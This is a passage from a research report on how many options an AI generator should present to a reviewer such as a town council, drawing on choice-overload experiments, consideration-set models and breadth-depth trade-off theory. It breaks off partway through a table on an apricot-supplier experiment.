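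This formula adds V to the one that *Economies of Extremes* (de Treville, Petty and Wager, 2014) reports from Dahan and Mendelson. For γ = 0.4, it is roughly (0.6 × bV/c)^1.67. Halving the cost of a test multiplies the best number of tests by 3.2, so total spending rises by about 60%, whereas under a Gumbel total spending stays the same. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) also finds that lower trial costs justify more trials when payoffs are skewed.

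The scale b means something different in each distribution, so the following table gives all four the same standard deviation. For contrast, it includes the uniform distribution, in which quality has an upper limit and every level below it is equally likely.

| Value of one standard deviation ÷ cost of one option | Best k, uniform | Best k, normal | Best k, Gumbel | Best k, heavy tail (γ = 0.4) |
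|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 10 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| 20 | 7 | 10 | 16 | 30 |
| 50 | 12 | 22 | 39 | 139 |

The tail hardly matters in the first two rows. A heavy tail can favour a shorter list there, because rare successes account for much of the standard deviation and the ordinary candidates are close together in quality. In the last row, the shape of the tail matters more than any other information the generator might have, and the best list length ranges from 12 to 139.

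A generator that guesses the wrong tail shows too few options or too many. In the row for 20, with 10 minutes of reading per option, showing 10 options when the tail is heavy loses the reviewer about 68 minutes' worth of value compared with the best list. Showing 30 when quality is normally distributed loses about 99 minutes' worth. Without evidence of a heavy tail, the shorter list is therefore the safer choice at these stakes.

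De Treville and colleagues looked for such evidence in the records of a European venture-capital firm. Over 11 years the firm received 3,631 proposals and judged about 766 worth evaluating. It evaluated about 700 of these and turned away the other 66 because its staff had no time. It invested in 35. An evaluation took about a week of one person's work, or $3,000 to $6,000 in salary.

De Treville and colleagues show that if the number of evaluated deals grows by some factor, the expected value of the best deals grows by that factor to the power γ. With γ at 0.4, evaluating 9% more deals raises the portfolio's value by about 3.5%. For an average American fund of $151 million, this is $5.3 million, and the extra evaluations would cost less than $500,000. The firm would probably have evaluated its most promising deals first, so they also tried a case in which the extra deals were 44% less likely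 to be exceptional, and the gain was still about $3 million.

The result depends on γ, and the evidence for γ = 0.4 is indirect. It comes from the proceeds of 2,037 IPOs of venture-backed companies in the United States, because data on investors' returns is mostly private. Companies that go public are also the successful ones, so they may not resemble the deals a firm has to sort through. Two statistical methods gave estimates of 0.41 ± 0.07 and 0.39 ± 0.07. A third, which used only the 155 largest IPOs, gave 0.47 ± 0.24.

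If it takes thousands of cases to estimate the tail this roughly, a council cannot estimate it from ten outlines. It would have to rely on records of similar projects, which can also be misleading. De Treville and colleagues cite research on patents and the returns to innovation in which a lognormal curve often fits the data as a whole better than a heavier-tailed one, because extreme cases are scarce. Anyone who picks the better-fitting curve will then underestimate the tail.

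### How many brands shoppers consider

Shoppers solve a version of this problem for themselves when they decide which brands to seriously consider. Marketing researchers call these brands the consideration set, and Hauser and Wernerfelt (1990), in *An Evaluation Cost Model of Consideration Sets*, ask why it usually contains several brands but far from all of them. They build on the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1961 that a rational buyer stops searching when the gain from another brand, which falls as the search goes on, no longer covers the constant cost of searching. In Stigler's model, however, only the best brand matters for later purchases once the buyer has found it.

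Hauser and Wernerfelt explain the larger set by letting a brand's value vary from one occasion to the next. The best wine depends on the meal, the guests and the weather. A shopper might keep retsina, a Greek wine that tastes of resin, for Greek dinners even if it is a poor choice on most evenings. In their model, the shopper evaluates a new brand once and spreads that effort over future purchases. Each brand in the set then takes a little thought at every purchase, and the shopper keeps it only if it raises the expected value of the best choice by enough to justify that thought.

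When the brands are equally good on average and their values follow normal distributions, this is the rule from the table of expected bests. A shopper adds brands until the next gain is smaller than the effort of considering another brand, with both measured in standard deviations of brand value. If a shopper considers exactly four brands, that effort must be between 0.13 and 0.18 standard deviations, because the fourth brand was worth adding and a fifth was not.

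Brands, like contractors' outlines, often differ in how promising they look beforehand. The Gumbel distribution can handle this too. If the options have average qualities m₁, m₂ and so on, the expected best of them is, apart from a constant,

b × ln(e^(m₁/b) + e^(m₂/b) + ...)

A new candidate is worth adding if it raises the expected quality of the best option on the list by at least c/V, where c is the effort of reviewing one option and V converts quality into the same units. Suppose bV/c is 10, where b is the scale of the uncertainty about each option's quality. If the list already has five equally promising options, a sixth is worth reviewing even if it looks worse than them by up to 0.64b. If the list has ten, another option has to look slightly better than the rest. A generator with a rough idea of each candidate's promise can therefore accept weaker candidates early on and should be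 more selective as the list grows.

Hauser and Wernerfelt collected consideration set sizes from published studies and from a commercial database of market tests. Each category had between 6 and 47 brands available. On average, shoppers considered 2.2 air fresheners, 3.5 painkillers, 4.0 coffees and 6.9 beers. Figures in the published studies ranged from two cars in Norway to eight cars in the United States.

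They then tested whether the model could explain how set sizes vary between shoppers. They assumed that the thinking cost, as a share of the standard deviation, follows a lognormal distribution across people, and fitted the model to data on deodorants, plastic wraps, laundry detergents and refrigerated juices. Of 299 deodorant buyers, 32% considered three brands and 23% considered four, compared with 34% and 20% in the fitted model. In all four categories the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The average thinking cost was between 0.2 and 0.25 standard deviations, which implies a set of three brands. One standard deviation is then four or five times the thinking cost of an option, and at that ratio the shape of the tail makes little difference.

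This fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because each set size corresponds to a range of thinking costs, so some distribution of costs would reproduce any pattern of set sizes exactly. The data show only that a simple, smooth distribution comes close, and nobody measured the costs directly. The lognormal distribution also failed the same statistical test in some larger samples of more than 900 people.

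The model also predicts that brands entering a market late will struggle, since each has to improve on what shoppers already consider. An earlier analysis of 129 brands found that the second brand to enter a market gets about 71% of the first brand's share, and the sixth gets 41%. Hauser and Wernerfelt's model gives 71% and 40%, but they chose its weights to match the earlier figures.

Their review also cites a model that predicts what shoppers buy. Knowing which brands a shopper considered accounted for 78% of what the model could explain, and the shopper's preferences among those brands accounted for the other 22%. What gets onto the list may therefore matter more than the comparisons made within it.

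A generator shouldn't simply copy the shoppers' three or four options. Shoppers choose their own sets after a quick look at the market, while a reviewer who is given a list may have to study every option on it. A bad choice also matters more to the town, which will have to live with its contractor's work for years, than to a shopper, who can buy another deodorant next month. The same rule would therefore give the council a longer list, unless the outlines took much longer to read.

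## What a longer list costs the reviewer

So far we have assumed that the council spends 10 minutes on each plan, however many plans it reads. Real reviewers can be faster if they skim, or much slower if they compare each new plan with all the others. A longer list can also lead them to pick a worse option, or none at all.

### Three ways for reviewing time to grow

Hick's law, which the psychologist William Edmund Hick published in 1952, is the best-known rule about how long people take to choose. In his experiments, people pressed the key that matched whichever of k lamps lit up, and their response time grew roughly with log₂(k + 1). Each doubling of the options therefore adds about the same amount of time. The law suits options that people already know and can find without inspecting each one, as when someone looking for Norway in an alphabetical list of countries skips most of the list.

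A reviewer who reads every option once takes linear time, so twice as many options take twice as long. A reviewer who compares every option with every other takes quadratic time, because k options make k(k − 1)/2 pairs. In the table below, the logarithmic reviewer takes 15 minutes times log₂(k + 1), the linear one 10 minutes per option and the quadratic one 10 minutes per pair. With these values, all three need half an hour for three options.

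| Options (k) | Logarithmic (minutes) | Linear (minutes) | Quadratic (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 6 | 42 | 60 | 150 |
| 12 | 56 | 120 | 660 |

If the council has never seen the plans, review time grows at least linearly with the number of plans, unless the council leaves some unread. Comparing the plans takes additional time, which depends on the method. Suppose it takes 10 minutes to read a plan and 2 minutes to compare two plans after reading both. If the council compares each new plan only with the best so far, 12 plans need 11 comparisons and take 142 minutes in all. If its members disagree about what matters and want every plan compared with every other, 12 plans need 66 comparisons and take 252 minutes. Total time grows linearly with the first method and quadratically with the second, though even with the second, reading takes up most of the time until the list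 reaches 11 plans.

The best number of options depends heavily on how review time grows with the length of the list. Suppose the outlines' quality is unknown and normally distributed, and an improvement of one standard deviation is worth 100 minutes. The best list has six outlines if the council only reads them, five if it also compares each outline with the best so far, and four if it compares all pairs. If review time grew logarithmically, the best list would have more than 10,000 outlines, because each extra one would soon add only a few seconds. Dong and colleagues assume a logarithmic search cost for their shopping assistant, which is plausible for products that shoppers can take in at a glance but a poor guide to documents that take 10 minutes to read.

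### Timing people with short and long lists

*The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input and Composition* (Buschek, Zürn and Eiband, 2021) measured the burden of longer lists when each option is a very short piece of AI output. In the study, 156 people each wrote four emails in an editor where GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, suggested phrases of up to four words. They wrote one email each with zero, one, three and six suggestions shown at a time, in an order that varied from person to person.

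| Suggestions at a time | Time to pick one (seconds) | Time to write the email (seconds) | Share of lists from which the writer kept a phrase | Writers who found the number "just right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 196 | | |
| 1 | 2.4 | 188 | 10% | 34% |
| 3 | 4.0 | 209 | 15% | 62% |
| 6 | 5.5 | 247 | 19% | 44% |

The time to pick a phrase grew roughly logarithmically with the length of the list. If each further suggestion had added as much time as the second and third did, picking from six would have taken 6.5 seconds. Hick's law, fitted to the times for the two shorter lists, predicts about 5.4. But people may also have saved time by not reading to the end. In lists of six, they chose the first phrase 5.8% of the times it appeared and the fifth and sixth 1.6%. GPT-2's phrases appeared in order of likelihood, so people may instead have chosen the lower ones less often because they were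 worse.

Writing the whole email took 59 seconds longer with six suggestions than with one, an increase of almost a third. Choosing suggestions accounts for less than half of the extra time, since people accepted about eight per email and each took about three seconds longer to pick. The rest probably went on lists that people looked at and dismissed. A longer list takes more time to review even when the reviewer uses nothing from it, and with six suggestions the writers kept nothing from four lists in five.

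The benefit grew slowly. Writers kept something from 15% of the lists of three and 19% of the lists of six. If every suggestion had an independent 10% chance of being useful, those figures would have been 27% and 47%. One likely reason for the gap is that the editor showed the most probable phrases instead of a varied set, so the extra ones often resembled the first. Non-native English speakers gained more from the longer lists than native speakers did, perhaps because finding a phrase themselves was harder for them.

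Longer AI output is more relevant to the council, but the measurements are cruder. He and colleagues analysed records of 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues review before merging, at one company. After the company set its target of doubling output, changes labelled as written by AI took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than other changes by the same developer in the same month, even after adjusting for size. They also received about 9% more human comments. The 20% figure includes time spent waiting, so it doesn't measure reading time. Developers and the company also decided which changes carried the AI label, so the comparison wasn't randomised.

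The figures on review depth are more useful. The number of changes more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. The share of changes that received a written comment from any human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of careful attention and to have given the additional changes a lighter look. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, though this measure would miss problems that take longer to appear. These reviewers accepted or rejected changes one at a time, so a council picking one plan out of 12 might spread its attention differently.

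Web search gives cleaner experiments on list length. Kelly and Azzopardi (*How many results per page?*, 2015) randomly assigned 36 people to search pages with three, six or ten results. People with three results per page turned more pages and still viewed about ten results per query, so splitting the list into pages did little to reduce how much they looked at. People with ten results per page opened and saved significantly more documents. They also reported the heaviest workload and the most difficulty finding what they needed, but with about a dozen people in each group, those differences were not statistically significant.

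Page length also affects browsing effort, because a searcher must scroll or click to see more results. Azzopardi and Zuccon (2016), in *Two scrolls or one click*, modelled how long people take to browse down a ranked list to a document they want to open, given how many results fit on the screen. According to *Exploring Choice Overload in Related-Article Recommendations in Digital Libraries* (2017), they concluded that showing ten results per page comes close to minimising this time. That finding applies to someone who stops at the first promising result, not to a reviewer who means to read everything.

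In *When More Is Less*, Oulasvirta, Hukkinen and Schwartz (2009) gave 24 people a search scenario and 30 seconds to choose the best result from a page of either six or 24. People were more satisfied with their choice, and more confident that it was right, when the page had six results. They had five seconds per result with six results and just over one with 24.

In *Choice overload in search engine use?*, Chiravirakul and Payne ran three further experiments with the same two list lengths. In the third, people with no time limit were more satisfied after choosing from 24 results, and people were more satisfied with six only when time was short. The ranking also strongly influenced what people chose, an effect similar to anchoring, which a later section covers. Both teams measured satisfaction, which is only a rough guide to whether people found the best result. The drone designers described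 at the start of this report provide more direct evidence, because they picked the best design less often from 8 or 16 options than from two.

### When people choose nothing

Psychologists use the term choice overload for several ways in which a larger set of options seems to leave people worse off. In the most famous example, a study published in 2000, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set out six jams on a supermarket table on some days and 24 on others, and offered shoppers a coupon towards a jar. Most people quote the purchase rates among shoppers who stopped at the table, which were 30% after seeing six jams and 3% after seeing 24 (Chernev, 2011, *Product Assortment and Consumer Choice*). As a share of everyone, including those who didn't stop, 12% bought jam on the days with six and 2% on the days with 24 (Dean, Ravindran and Stoye, 2022, *A Better Test of Choice Overload*). The gap is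 narrower because the larger display persuaded more people to stop, and some of them may never have been likely buyers.

Other researchers have had trouble repeating such results. Dean and colleagues cite two failed replications and two meta-analyses, which are studies that pool the results of earlier experiments. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd pooled 63 experiments in 2010 and found an average effect of about zero, with large differences between experiments. Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman pooled 99 in 2015 and argued that overload is real and appears more often under four conditions:

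- The decision is difficult, for example because time is short.
- The options are hard to compare with each other.
- People are unsure of their own preferences, such as how to weigh several criteria.
- People are not committed to choosing anything, as when they are only browsing.

The two findings are compatible. Suppose that in half of all experiments a longer list makes people 10 percentage points more likely to choose nothing, and in the other half it makes them 10 points less likely. The average effect would be zero, even though list length mattered in every experiment. A researcher who sorted the experiments by condition would find overload in one half.

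An average effect of zero also doesn't mean that long lists do no harm. A longer list should normally reduce the number of people who walk away, since more of them find something they like. Dean and colleagues estimate this effect for the jams. If 12% of shoppers find something to buy among six jams, and each shopper is equally likely to like any jam, the chance of liking a given jam is about 2%. About 38% should then find something among 24, but only 2% bought. The effect of overload in that experiment is therefore the gap between 38% and 2%, rather than between 12% and 2%. By the same reasoning, when equal numbers buy from the short and the long list, overload may be cancelling the benefit of the extra options.

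Three of the four conditions apply to the town council. It has little time, flood plans are hard to compare, and it is unsure how to weigh protection against cost. The third condition complicates the generator's choice of how many plans to show, because unknown priorities were also the main reason for showing several. The fourth mostly does not apply, since the council has to do something about the floods, but it may still delay the decision.

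Retailers have found that they can shorten a list without losing many sales if they cut the right items. Chernev describes one study in which removing 10% of the products, all of them less popular, raised sales by 4%, and another in which cuts of up to 54% among the slow sellers often had no significant effect on sales or on how varied the range seemed. Such cuts reduce reading time but hardly increase regret, which is the aim of a regret-minimising list. However, Chernev also reports experiments in which shoppers delayed buying because they weren't sure that the products in front of them represented everything available. A generator that produces a short list can reduce that worry by showing how many candidates there were and how it chose among them.

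### Why both too few and too many options can put people off

*When More Alternatives Lead to Less Choice* (Kuksov and Villas-Boas, 2009) explains overload with a rational shopper for whom reading takes effort, without assuming confusion or discomfort.

Suppose a seller spaces options evenly along a line from 0 to 1, and a shopper knows which point on the line would suit her perfectly. Her payoff falls by t times the distance between that point and the option she takes, and by c for each option she reads. She knows the spacing and the number of options, but she can't tell where an option lies until she reads it. At each step she can read another option, take one she has read, take an unread one at random, or leave with nothing. She leaves if the expected loss from reading and poor fit exceeds the value of her ideal option.

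Suppose t is 100 minutes and c is 5, and that the value of the ideal option varies evenly between 0 and 50 minutes across shoppers. The formulas of Kuksov and Villas-Boas then give:

| Options | Average cost of reading and poor fit (minutes) | Share of shoppers who choose something |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 | 50.0% |
| 2 | 17.3 | 65.5% |
| 3 | 16.4 | 67.2% |
| Unlimited | 25.2 | 49.6% |

A single option in the middle of the line needs no reading, but it is on average a quarter of the line away from what a shopper wants. With two options, she needs to read only one, because she can infer the other's position from it. With three, she reads about 1.7 on average. With two or three options, she usually gets the one nearest to what she wants.

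With unlimited options, the shopper reads more and ends up with a worse fit than she would with three. She stops at the first option that is close enough, within about 0.22 of her ideal point, rather than looking for the nearest. A shopper near the middle of the line reads 2.2 options on average to find one. Reading an option no longer helps her locate the others. Slightly fewer shoppers choose something than when the seller offers only one option.

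Kuksov and Villas-Boas give an approximate formula for the best number of options:

n = √(t/(2c) − 1)

Here n is the number of options shown, which this report calls k. If t is 100 minutes, the best number is two when reading each option takes 10 minutes, three when it takes 5 and seven when it takes 1. For long lists, the effort of reading each option has to fall to about a quarter to justify showing twice as many. Under the Gumbel formula for options of unknown quality, halving that effort was enough.

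Shoppers also differ in how many options they want. In the example, those within 0.15 of the middle of the line do best with one option, because it will be close to what they want. Those between 0.15 and about 0.31 from the middle do best with two, and those further out prefer three. So among these three lists, a council will prefer a longer one the more unusual its priorities are.

This argument depends on how the options are spaced. If they were independent random draws, and the shopper could stop reading whenever she liked, a longer list would never hurt her, because she could ignore the rest. A longer list is a problem here because she can learn something from a small, well-spaced list that she can't learn from a huge one. A generator can give the council the same help if the engineers label each plan by its emphasis, such as "strongest protection" or "lowest cost". The council can then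 go straight to the plans near its own priorities and spend less effort reading. Kuksov and Villas-Boas similarly suggest that sellers group options that are easy to compare instead of mixing them with others, and they expect that a seller who does this can offer more options.

### An experiment with right answers

In most studies of overload, nobody can say which option a person should have chosen. Dean and colleagues avoided this problem by making each option a sum in words, such as "three plus zero plus nine minus two", and paying people 50 cents for each point in the sum they chose. There were 12 such options, plus a default worth 7 points ($3.50) that the computer had already selected and that needed no arithmetic. Only two of the 12 were worth more than the default, one at 8 points and the other at 10.

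Each of the 1,832 participants made ten choices. In one, they saw all 12 options and the default. In the other nine, they saw the default with one or two options, which the computer picked at random from the 78 possible sets of that size.

A conventional comparison would have found no overload. People took the default in 22.3% of choices from the full set and in 70.7% of choices from the small sets. But most of the small sets contained nothing better than the default, so taking it was often right. The counts that Dean and colleagues publish for each set allow a fairer comparison:

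| Options besides the default | Share who took the default |
|---|---|
| The 10-point option | 10.3% |
| The 10-point option and the 8-point option | 11.4% |
| The 10-point option and one worth no more than the default | 14.9% |
| All 12 options | 22.3% |

The share of people who took the default was twice as high with 12 options as with two. Adding just one useless option to the pair raised that share from 10.3% to 14.9%. Everyone prefers more money to less, so nobody who takes the 10-point option from a pair should prefer the default when there are 12 options.

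Dean and colleagues set out two tests that would catch such cases in other experiments. The simpler one compares the full set with every smaller set, instead of with one small set or the average of several. If people take the default more often from the full set than from at least one smaller set, the longer list has put some of them off. The researcher has to correct for making many comparisons, since one of 78 small sets will have an unusually low default rate by luck. Even after a strict correction, the probability of getting the result here by chance alone was about 0.00003. Among 32 earlier studies that used the default as their measure, Dean and colleagues found none that had made this comparison, and 20 had only one small set to compare with.

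The second test is stricter and also uses choices from the smaller sets to infer how people's preferences differ. Suppose there are three options, and 20% of people prefer each one to the default when it is the only alternative. When any two are offered, 40% choose one of them. The groups who like each option therefore don't overlap, and at least 60% should choose something when all three are offered. If only 50% do, overload has put some people off, even though 50% is a larger share than chose an option from any smaller set.

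Under the stricter test, overload began with two options plus the default. The data did not fit a model in which people are rational except when they face the full set, but they did fit one in which people can also give up when they face two options plus the default. This result is less secure than the main one, because when Dean and colleagues repeated the analysis on half of the participants, they could no longer reject the first model.

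Some participants may also have reasonably decided that a dozen sums were not worth the trouble. The best option was worth only $1.50 more than the default, and the computer paid out on just one of the ten choices, so finding it was worth about 15 cents on average. The reason makes little difference for a generator, because the reviewer still left part of the list unread and missed the best option. But the percentages could be much smaller when a good choice is worth hours instead of cents.

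Overload also seems to occur only when there is a tempting fallback. Dean and colleagues applied their tests to an earlier experiment in which people chose from every possible subset of six lotteries, always with a default available. They found no overload, and suggest that this was because the default was obviously worse than the lotteries. A council has a tempting fallback if the status quo is tolerable or the engineers have marked one plan as recommended. Long menus of retirement funds, which a later section covers, often have one too.

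### Giving up partway through the list

de Lara and Dean (2024), in *Rational Choice Overload*, tested whether people avoid long lists from the start or give up while reading them. They hid the options, which were again sums in words, and 621 participants uncovered them one at a time by pressing a button. Each list had a default and 1, 10, 15 or 20 other options, and people could stop at any point.

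Most of the overload came from people who started reading and stopped before finding anything better than the default. The later the first good option appeared, the more likely they were to take the default. In Kuksov and Villas-Boas's model, by contrast, anyone who starts reading ends up choosing something, and the others leave without reading anything. The experiment doesn't directly test their model, because its options were random draws instead of points spread along a line, and the model predicts less overload for random draws.

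De Lara and Dean prove that overload can't occur if every option takes the same effort to read and the reader knows how good the options tend to be. They identify three changes that make it possible. The reader may get tired, so that each option takes more effort than the last. She may decide in advance how many to read. Or she may not know how good the list is, and take a run of poor options as a sign that the rest are poor too.

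In one experiment, about half of the participants were told that each list came from either a better or a worse source, and the rest were told that all lists came from one source. People in the first group were more likely to settle for the default when the options they had seen pointed to the worse source. The position of an option in the list also affected when people stopped, which is consistent with tiredness. People also took account of the best option they had found so far, which does not fit a plan to read a fixed number of options.

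Because reviewers tire, the linear estimate of reviewing time is too low for long lists, even for a reviewer who makes no comparisons. Tiredness is also a reason to have a generator with a rough estimate of quality list the most promising options first, so that fewer reviewers give up before reaching one. However, this gives the generator's ranking more influence on the choice.

### Orders from a food-delivery platform

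Laboratory experiments last minutes, which may be too short for people to learn to handle long lists. *Choice Frictions in Large Assortments* follows customers of an online food-delivery platform as its selection grew. Larger selections brought in more new customers, but customers who stayed on the platform ordered less often. The study explains the drop with a model in which attention takes effort and customers know only part of what is on offer. In simulations of that model, showing existing customers a smaller selection chosen to suit them could increase revenue.

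As with the jam display, people were drawn to the longer list and then bought less from it. Asking a council beforehand whether it would like to see five plans or 20 may therefore give a misleading answer, because it will think about the plans it might miss and not the time it will spend reading. However, order frequency is an indirect measure. Customers who order less often may still be choosing better meals, and they can cook instead of ordering, while the council still needs a flood defence.

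## Dividing fixed review time between more options and closer study

So far the council has spent as long reading as its list required. Many reviewers instead have a fixed slot, such as an hour on the agenda. Each outline added then leaves less time for the others, and a council that skims an outline in three minutes will judge it less accurately than one that studies it for 20. A longer list is still more likely to include the best outline, but the council is less likely to recognise it. Researchers call this the breadth-depth trade-off. The right length for the slot depends on the stakes, but this section treats it as fixed.

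### Capacity

Ramírez-Ruiz and Moreno-Bote (2021), in *Optimal allocation of finite sampling capacity in accumulator models of multi-alternative decision making*, solve this problem for a reviewer who can't initially tell the options apart and has to divide her time among them before studying any of them. Studying an option gives her an estimate of its quality with a random error whose variance is inversely proportional to the time she spends on it. Four times as much study therefore halves the typical error. She then picks the option with the highest estimate.

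Everything in the problem except the number of options can be put into one number, which they call capacity:

C = T × (variance of quality ÷ variance of the error after one minute of study)

T is the total time in minutes. Suppose the council has 60 minutes, and ten minutes of study give an estimate whose error is as large as the spread (the standard deviation of quality among the outlines). The error variance after one minute is then ten times the variance of quality, so C is 6. This means the council has time to study six outlines long enough for error and real differences to contribute equally to the variation in its estimates.

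The error makes estimates look more spread out than the outlines really are. If the council puts an outline 20 points above average after ten minutes, half of the variation in such estimates is noise, so the outline is on average only 10 points above. Once the council corrects for this, its estimates vary less than true quality does, by a factor of √(1 + k/C) when it divides its time equally among k outlines. It picks the best of k such estimates. If quality is normally distributed, therefore,

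expected quality of the pick = average quality + spread × (expected best of k) ÷ √(1 + k/C)

Each added outline raises the expected best of k by less than the one before, and also raises the divisor. With unlimited time, the divisor is 1 and the formula gives the values for a council that judges without error.

When C is very small, the 1 under the square root hardly matters, and the best k maximises the expected best of k divided by √k. This ratio is 0.515 for four options, 0.520 for five and 0.517 for six, so five is best. Ramírez-Ruiz and Moreno-Bote show that five is best for any distribution of quality if capacity is small enough, because the error is then so much larger than the differences in quality that the estimates follow a bell curve.

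With normally distributed quality, the formula gives five options only when C is below about a third. In the council's case, that means a review lasting little more than three minutes, or about 40 seconds per outline. Five is therefore not a general limit on how many options people should consider.

When capacity is large, the best number of options grows more slowly than capacity, so each option also gets more time. For normally distributed quality, Ramírez-Ruiz and Moreno-Bote derive the approximate rule k × ln k = C, where k is the best number of options and C is capacity. The rule becomes accurate only slowly as capacity grows. At a capacity of 100, it gives about 30 options, while the full formula gives about 50. Still, a reviewer who used 30 would lose only about 2% of the gain over picking at random.

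They also searched numerically for a way to divide the time that beats equal shares and found none, at least when quality is normally distributed. That result depends on the options looking alike at the start. They expect the best number of options to be smaller if the reviewer already has some idea which ones are good.

### An hour for the council

Part of the time a reviewer spends on an option may not improve her estimate of how good it is. The council may need five minutes of its hour to work out what a contractor is proposing before it can begin to judge the proposal. The table shows how much better than average the council's pick is, in standard deviations, with and without this setup time.

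| Outlines shown | Minutes of study each, no setup | Quality of the pick | Minutes of study each after 5 minutes of setup | Quality of the pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 0.49 | 25 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.69 | 15 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 15 | 0.80 | 10 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 12 | 0.86 | 7 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 10 | 0.90 | 5 | 0.73 |
| 8 | 7.5 | 0.93 | 2.5 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.46 |
| 12 | 5 | 0.94 | 0 | 0 |
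| 20 | 3 | 0.90 | | |

Without setup time, the council should read 10 or 11 outlines, as both numbers give equally good results to three decimal places. With five minutes of setup per outline, it should read five, because setup for 12 would use up the whole hour before the council had judged any of them. Five is also the answer when capacity is small, but that is a coincidence.

Without setup time, showing any number of outlines from 6 to 20 gives a pick within 5% of the best possible. With setup time, the number matters more. Five is best, and four or six come within 3% of it, but eight lose 15% and ten lose 38%. If one standard deviation is worth 100 minutes to the council, showing four outlines instead of five loses about two minutes' worth of value, and showing ten loses 28.

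An engineer who is unsure about setup time should choose the shorter list, because showing five outlines when there is no setup time loses 9%, while showing ten when setup takes five minutes loses 38%. The formula also leaves out tiredness and the temptation to give up, which are further reasons to choose the shorter list when two lengths score about the same.

The best number changes with the circumstances as follows:

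| Change | Best number, no setup time | Best number, 5 minutes of setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 or 11 | 5 |
| Twice as much time | 14 or 15 | 8 |
| Twice the spread in quality | about 21 | 7 |

Doubling the spread quadruples capacity, because capacity depends on the variance. Without setup time, doubling the spread is therefore as good as having four hours instead of one. With setup time, it changes the best number of outlines less than doubling the time does, because each outline takes five minutes to understand however much the outlines differ. Seven outlines already use 35 of the 60 minutes this way. The optimum is flat here too, since six outlines are only 0.2% worse than seven.

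A generator can also reduce the setup time, for example by putting every outline into the same format with the same headings. If that halved the setup time to two and a half minutes, the best number of outlines to show would rise from five to seven, and the quality of the pick would rise from 0.75 to 0.83 standard deviations. If a one-page table of past cost overruns halved the error variance of the council's estimates for any given study time, the council would be as well off as if it had twice as long to study the outlines.

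To use the formula, the council needs to know how noisy its judgements are. It could ask two members to study the same outlines separately for ten minutes each and score them. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5, noise and real quality contribute equally to the variation in scores, as the example assumes. A correlation of 0.3 would reduce capacity from 6 to about 2.6, and the best number of outlines without setup time from 10 or 11 to 8. The method only works if the two members care about the same things and don't make the same mistakes, because a shared bias would make their judgement look better than it is.

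### When study comes in whole units

A year earlier, Moreno-Bote, Ramírez-Ruiz and two colleagues published a model that leads to quite different advice for small capacities (*Heuristics and optimal solutions to the breadth–depth dilemma*, 2020). In the model, the reviewer has a fixed number of looks. Each look at an option gives a yes or a no, and better options give yes more often.

Suppose the council can phone a fixed number of the contractors' former clients, and each client says only whether the work was satisfactory. The council has to decide whom to call before it hears any answers. If a contractor's share of satisfied clients is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, the formula in the paper gives the expected share for the contractor it picks:

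| Calls available | Contractors × calls to clients of each | Expected share of satisfied clients |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 × 1 | 65% |
| 4 | 2 × 2 | 61% |
| 10 | 10 × 1 | 67% |
| 10 | 5 × 2 | 72% |
| 10 | 2 × 5 | 64% |
| 100 | 100 × 1 | 67% |
| 100 | 20 × 5 | 85% |
| 100 | 10 × 10 | 87% |
| 100 | 5 × 20 | 82% |

With four calls, the council should spread them as widely as possible. With 100, one call per contractor does badly, because about half the contractors will have a satisfied client and the council has no way to choose among them. A contractor whose only contacted client was satisfied will, on average, satisfy two thirds of clients, so the average result can't rise above 67% however many contractors there are.

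Moreno-Bote and colleagues find that when quality is evenly distributed, one look per option is best up to about five looks in total. When good options are rare, this holds up to about ten looks, and when they are common, closer study of fewer options becomes better at three. When there are many looks, the best number of options is roughly the square root of the number of looks, so a council that can make four times as many calls should consider about twice as many contractors. The best number of options grows faster when good options are rare, as the number of looks to the power 0.64 instead of about 0.5.

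Dividing looks unevenly is usually slightly better in this model. With five looks, for example, the best plan is to look twice at one option and once at each of three others. But a reviewer who follows simple rules does almost as well. With up to seven looks, each option gets one look. With more, the reviewer divides them evenly among a number of options equal to the square root of the number of looks. Compared with the best plan, these rules lost at most about 5% when quality was evenly distributed and close to 10% in the worst case, with around ten looks and few good options.

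The two models give different results for small capacities because the later one lets a reviewer divide time among options, while the earlier one uses looks that can't be divided. A reviewer with a single look can learn about only one option, but a reviewer with the same amount of time can spend a fifth of it on each of five options. The later model fits a council that can skim documents, and the earlier one fits a council that makes phone calls or commissions site visits.

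For large capacities, the growth of the best number of options, k, depends on the kind of error. If quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of k options leads the runner-up by about 1/k, so the reviewer's error has to be about that small. When errors are the same size for good and bad options, this takes study time per option in proportion to k², and total time in proportion to k³. The best k therefore grows with the cube root of total time, which is close to what Ramírez-Ruiz and Moreno-Bote find for evenly spread quality. Yes-or-no answers are more reliable for the best options, since nearly all the clients of an excellent contractor agree. Calls per contractor then need to rise only in proportion to k, so the best k grows with the square root of total time. When Moreno-Bote and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no answers with normally distributed readings, the exponent fell to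 0.35.

### An experiment with apricot suppliers

People seem to handle this trade-off fairly well when the rules are clear. In *Balance between breadth and depth in human many-alternative decisions*, 126 people recruited online played a game about buying apricots. In each round, a player saw 10 or 32 suppliers and received 2 to 32 coins. Each coin bought one apricot from a supplier of the player's choice, and players learned which apricots were good only after spending every coin. They then bought 100 apricots from one of the suppliers they had tried. The goal was to collect as many good apricots as possible over the whole game.

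With few coins, players tried nearly as many suppliers as they had coins. With 32 coins, they tried about 13 suppliers, or 0.4 per coin. The change was gradual rather than the sharp switch that theory predicts, perhaps because players were inconsistent or switched at different points.

The researchers fitted a power law relating the number of suppliers tried to the coin budget. An exponent of 1 would mean that players always spread their coins as widely as possible, and a lower exponent would mean that they concentrate their coins more as their budget grows.

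| Market | Average share of good apricots | Best exponent | Players' exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
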